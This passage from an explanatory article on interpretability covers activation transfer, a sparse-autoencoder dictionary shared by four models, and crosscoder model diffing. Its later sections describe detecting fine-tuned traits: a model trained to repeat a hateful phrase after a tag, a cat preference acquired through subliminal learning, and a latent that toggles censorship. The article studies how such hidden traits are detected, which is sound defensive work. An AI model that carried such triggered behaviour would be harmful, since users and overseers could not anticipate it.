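Only the first pair showed an effect (p = 0.047 after correcting for testing three pairs). Even this result is weak, because the 30 trials were ten questions, each run with three random seeds. If the seven successes out of 30 (23.3%) came from only three questions, a test that counted each question once would give a p-value of 0.25.

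The successful replies usually didn't answer the original question. For example, when given an activation for "What is the square of 9?", Phi-3-mini wrote about the area of a triangle. The transfer seems to have carried the general subject but not the question.

The failures with Mistral show that translating activations well doesn't guarantee an effect on the output. They don't show that Mistral represents questions differently, because the experimental setup could also explain them. Cárdenas Piepereit compressed Mistral to 4 bits, used a base model that isn't trained to answer questions, and may have chosen a poor layer. Zhou and colleagues had more success with simple facts, but their models all had the same architecture.

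### One dictionary for four models

Researchers can compare the parts that make up activations instead of translating whole activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, called *latents*, and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. Ideally each latent stands for one recognisable thing, such as geology or the word "free".

Researchers usually train a separate dictionary for every model. In *SharedSAE* (September 2026), Ognev, Vasson and colleagues trained a single dictionary for the base versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. It has 32,768 latents and uses 128 of them at a time. Each model has its own encoder, which turns activations into latents, and its own decoder, which turns latents back into activations. Latent 8319 can therefore stand for the word "free" in every model while being a different direction in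 each.

The shared dictionary captured 96.6% as much of the variation in activations as separate dictionaries did. When latents were selected separately for each model, the typical latent's activations correlated at 0.79 between models, compared with 0.43 for latents matched across separate dictionaries.

Part of this agreement comes from the training objective, which rewards latents chosen for one model if they also help rebuild the others' activations. In an earlier version, dropping that reward lowered the correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. Better evidence comes from Tencent's Hunyuan 1.8B, which wasn't involved in building the dictionary. Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and trained only a new encoder and decoder for Hunyuan, and the result rebuilt its activations as well as a separate dictionary did.

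Ognev and colleagues conclude that "Sharedness is a property of the models, not of the shared training text." Here "training text" means the text used to train the dictionary, which was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of filtered web pages. When they repeated the measurements on Wikipedia, which the dictionary had not been trained on, the typical correlation was still 0.72. Their conclusion does not address whether the models agree because the models were trained on the same documents.

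The dictionary's agreement therefore isn't limited to one corpus. But all four language models had probably trained on Wikipedia and many of the same web pages, so the test can't show whether the agreement comes from shared training data. Researchers could check by fitting a shared dictionary to models trained on separate documents.

Ognev and colleagues also tested the latents' effects by adding each of 280 latents to each model's activations and listing the 30 tokens that it made more likely. For a typical latent, two models' lists overlapped by 19%, compared with 0% for mismatched latents. The true agreement is probably higher, because this measure doesn't count translations as matches. For example, a latent for geological layers promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen.

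In a test of 12 latents, steering at the strength of a strong natural activation raised the share of texts that showed the intended concept by 16 to 22 percentage points. Steering with random latents of the same size changed it by at most 4 points. Latents for broad topics often worked, but latents for month names never did, at any strength. So a latent can detect the same thing in four models without causing any of them to write about it.

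### Comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version

Comparing a base model with a version that the same lab fine-tuned from it, known as *model diffing*, avoids much of the confounding between labs. Suppose an internal statistic has the value m in the base model, and that post-training adds t. Then

y(chat) − y(base) = (m + t) − m = t.

Everything the two versions inherited from pretraining, including the influence of Common Crawl and of any earlier model, is in m, so it cancels when they are compared. Statisticians call this a *matched design*. The two versions also have the same width and usually similar directions, so researchers can subtract their activations directly.

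The difference, t, still combines the effects of everything the lab used in post-training, which might include example answers, human ratings and another company's chatbot. This difference may also be specific to that base model, since the same post-training could affect another one differently. Because m cancels, the comparison can't explain why base models from different labs resemble one another.

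A *crosscoder* is a shared dictionary for this purpose. Each latent has one activation value f and two directions, one for each model. If its direction in the base model has a length near zero, researchers take the latent to be new in the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, show that this can be an artefact. The original training method charges each latent a penalty of

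f × (length in base + length in chat).

If the base model uses a concept only weakly, the crosscoder's penalty can shrink the base model's direction for that concept to zero, even though the concept is present. The penalty is also the same whether one latent represents a concept in both models or two latents each represent it in one model, so the crosscoder may split a shared concept in two.

Both problems were common in a comparison of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original method labelled 3,176 latents as exclusive to the chat model, but most were not. A different method, which has no length penalty and keeps only the strongest latents in each batch, largely fixed this. The chat-only latents it found included some for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings.

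Minder and colleagues then used patching to see whether such latents matter. They took the base model's activation and added the chat model's directions for a chosen set of latents S:

h′ = h(base) + Σ f_j d_j(chat), summed over the latents j in S.

They passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured how far its predictions were from normal. Using the improved method, they ranked 3,176 latents by how specific to the chat model they seemed. Near the start of a reply, the top half closed 50% of the gap between the base activations and the chat model's normal behaviour, while the bottom half closed 6%. With the original method, ranking latents the same way didn't identify the more important ones.

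Even a latent that passes this test may not be new. Fine-tuning could have created it or made an existing feature respond to different text, and Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder can't distinguish these two cases.

The dictionary's limited size probably causes another artefact. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that latents exclusive to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many fired in unrelated contexts. They reproduced the high activity in artificial data when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450 features. A shared latent helps reconstruct both models' activations, so an exclusive latent has to combine several features to reduce the reconstruction error as much.

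Crosscoders can also compare models from different labs, but the comparison is then no longer matched. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, reserving part of the dictionary for features exclusive to each model. In Qwen they found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and steering with it switched censorship on and off. In Llama they found one for American exceptionalism. Reserving space helped them find more exclusive features in artificial data, but it also produced more false ones. Steering shows what the Qwen latent does, but not whether it came from pretraining text or from post-training. Comparing Qwen's base and chat versions would help determine which.

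Researchers often test these methods on models fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, which may make the methods look better than they are. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* covers 33 such models. The researchers averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts. Steering with this difference made the models write text like their fine-tuning data. An AI agent that saw the results worked out the general purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only chat with the models.

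One of the 33 models was a Qwen model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, and the difference between its activations and the original model's pointed to words such as "cat" and "kitty". Researchers who have the original model may therefore be able to detect a trait that a student model picked up through subliminal learning.

Ordinary chat training left little or no such trace, and mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data greatly weakened the trace. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues got their best result, in which about 90% of exclusive latents matched the expected behaviour, from a model trained to repeat a hateful phrase after a certain tag. A change that narrow is probably much easier to find than the changes from a lab's full post-training.

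### Which intervention answers which question

The table pairs each kind of intervention with the two causal questions.

| | Why is the feature there? | What does the feature do? |
|---|---|---|
| **Change the training and retrain** | Answers this for the recipe tested. For example, attention sinks nearly vanish when attention weights no longer have to add up to 1. | Gives only weak evidence, because the new recipe also changes other things that could affect behaviour. |
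| **Change activations in a finished model** | Doesn't answer this. A feature can have the same effect whether it came from web text, inherited weights or another model's outputs. | Answers this for the model, layer and inputs tested, if control directions have less effect. A null result may only mean that the model has another copy of the information. |
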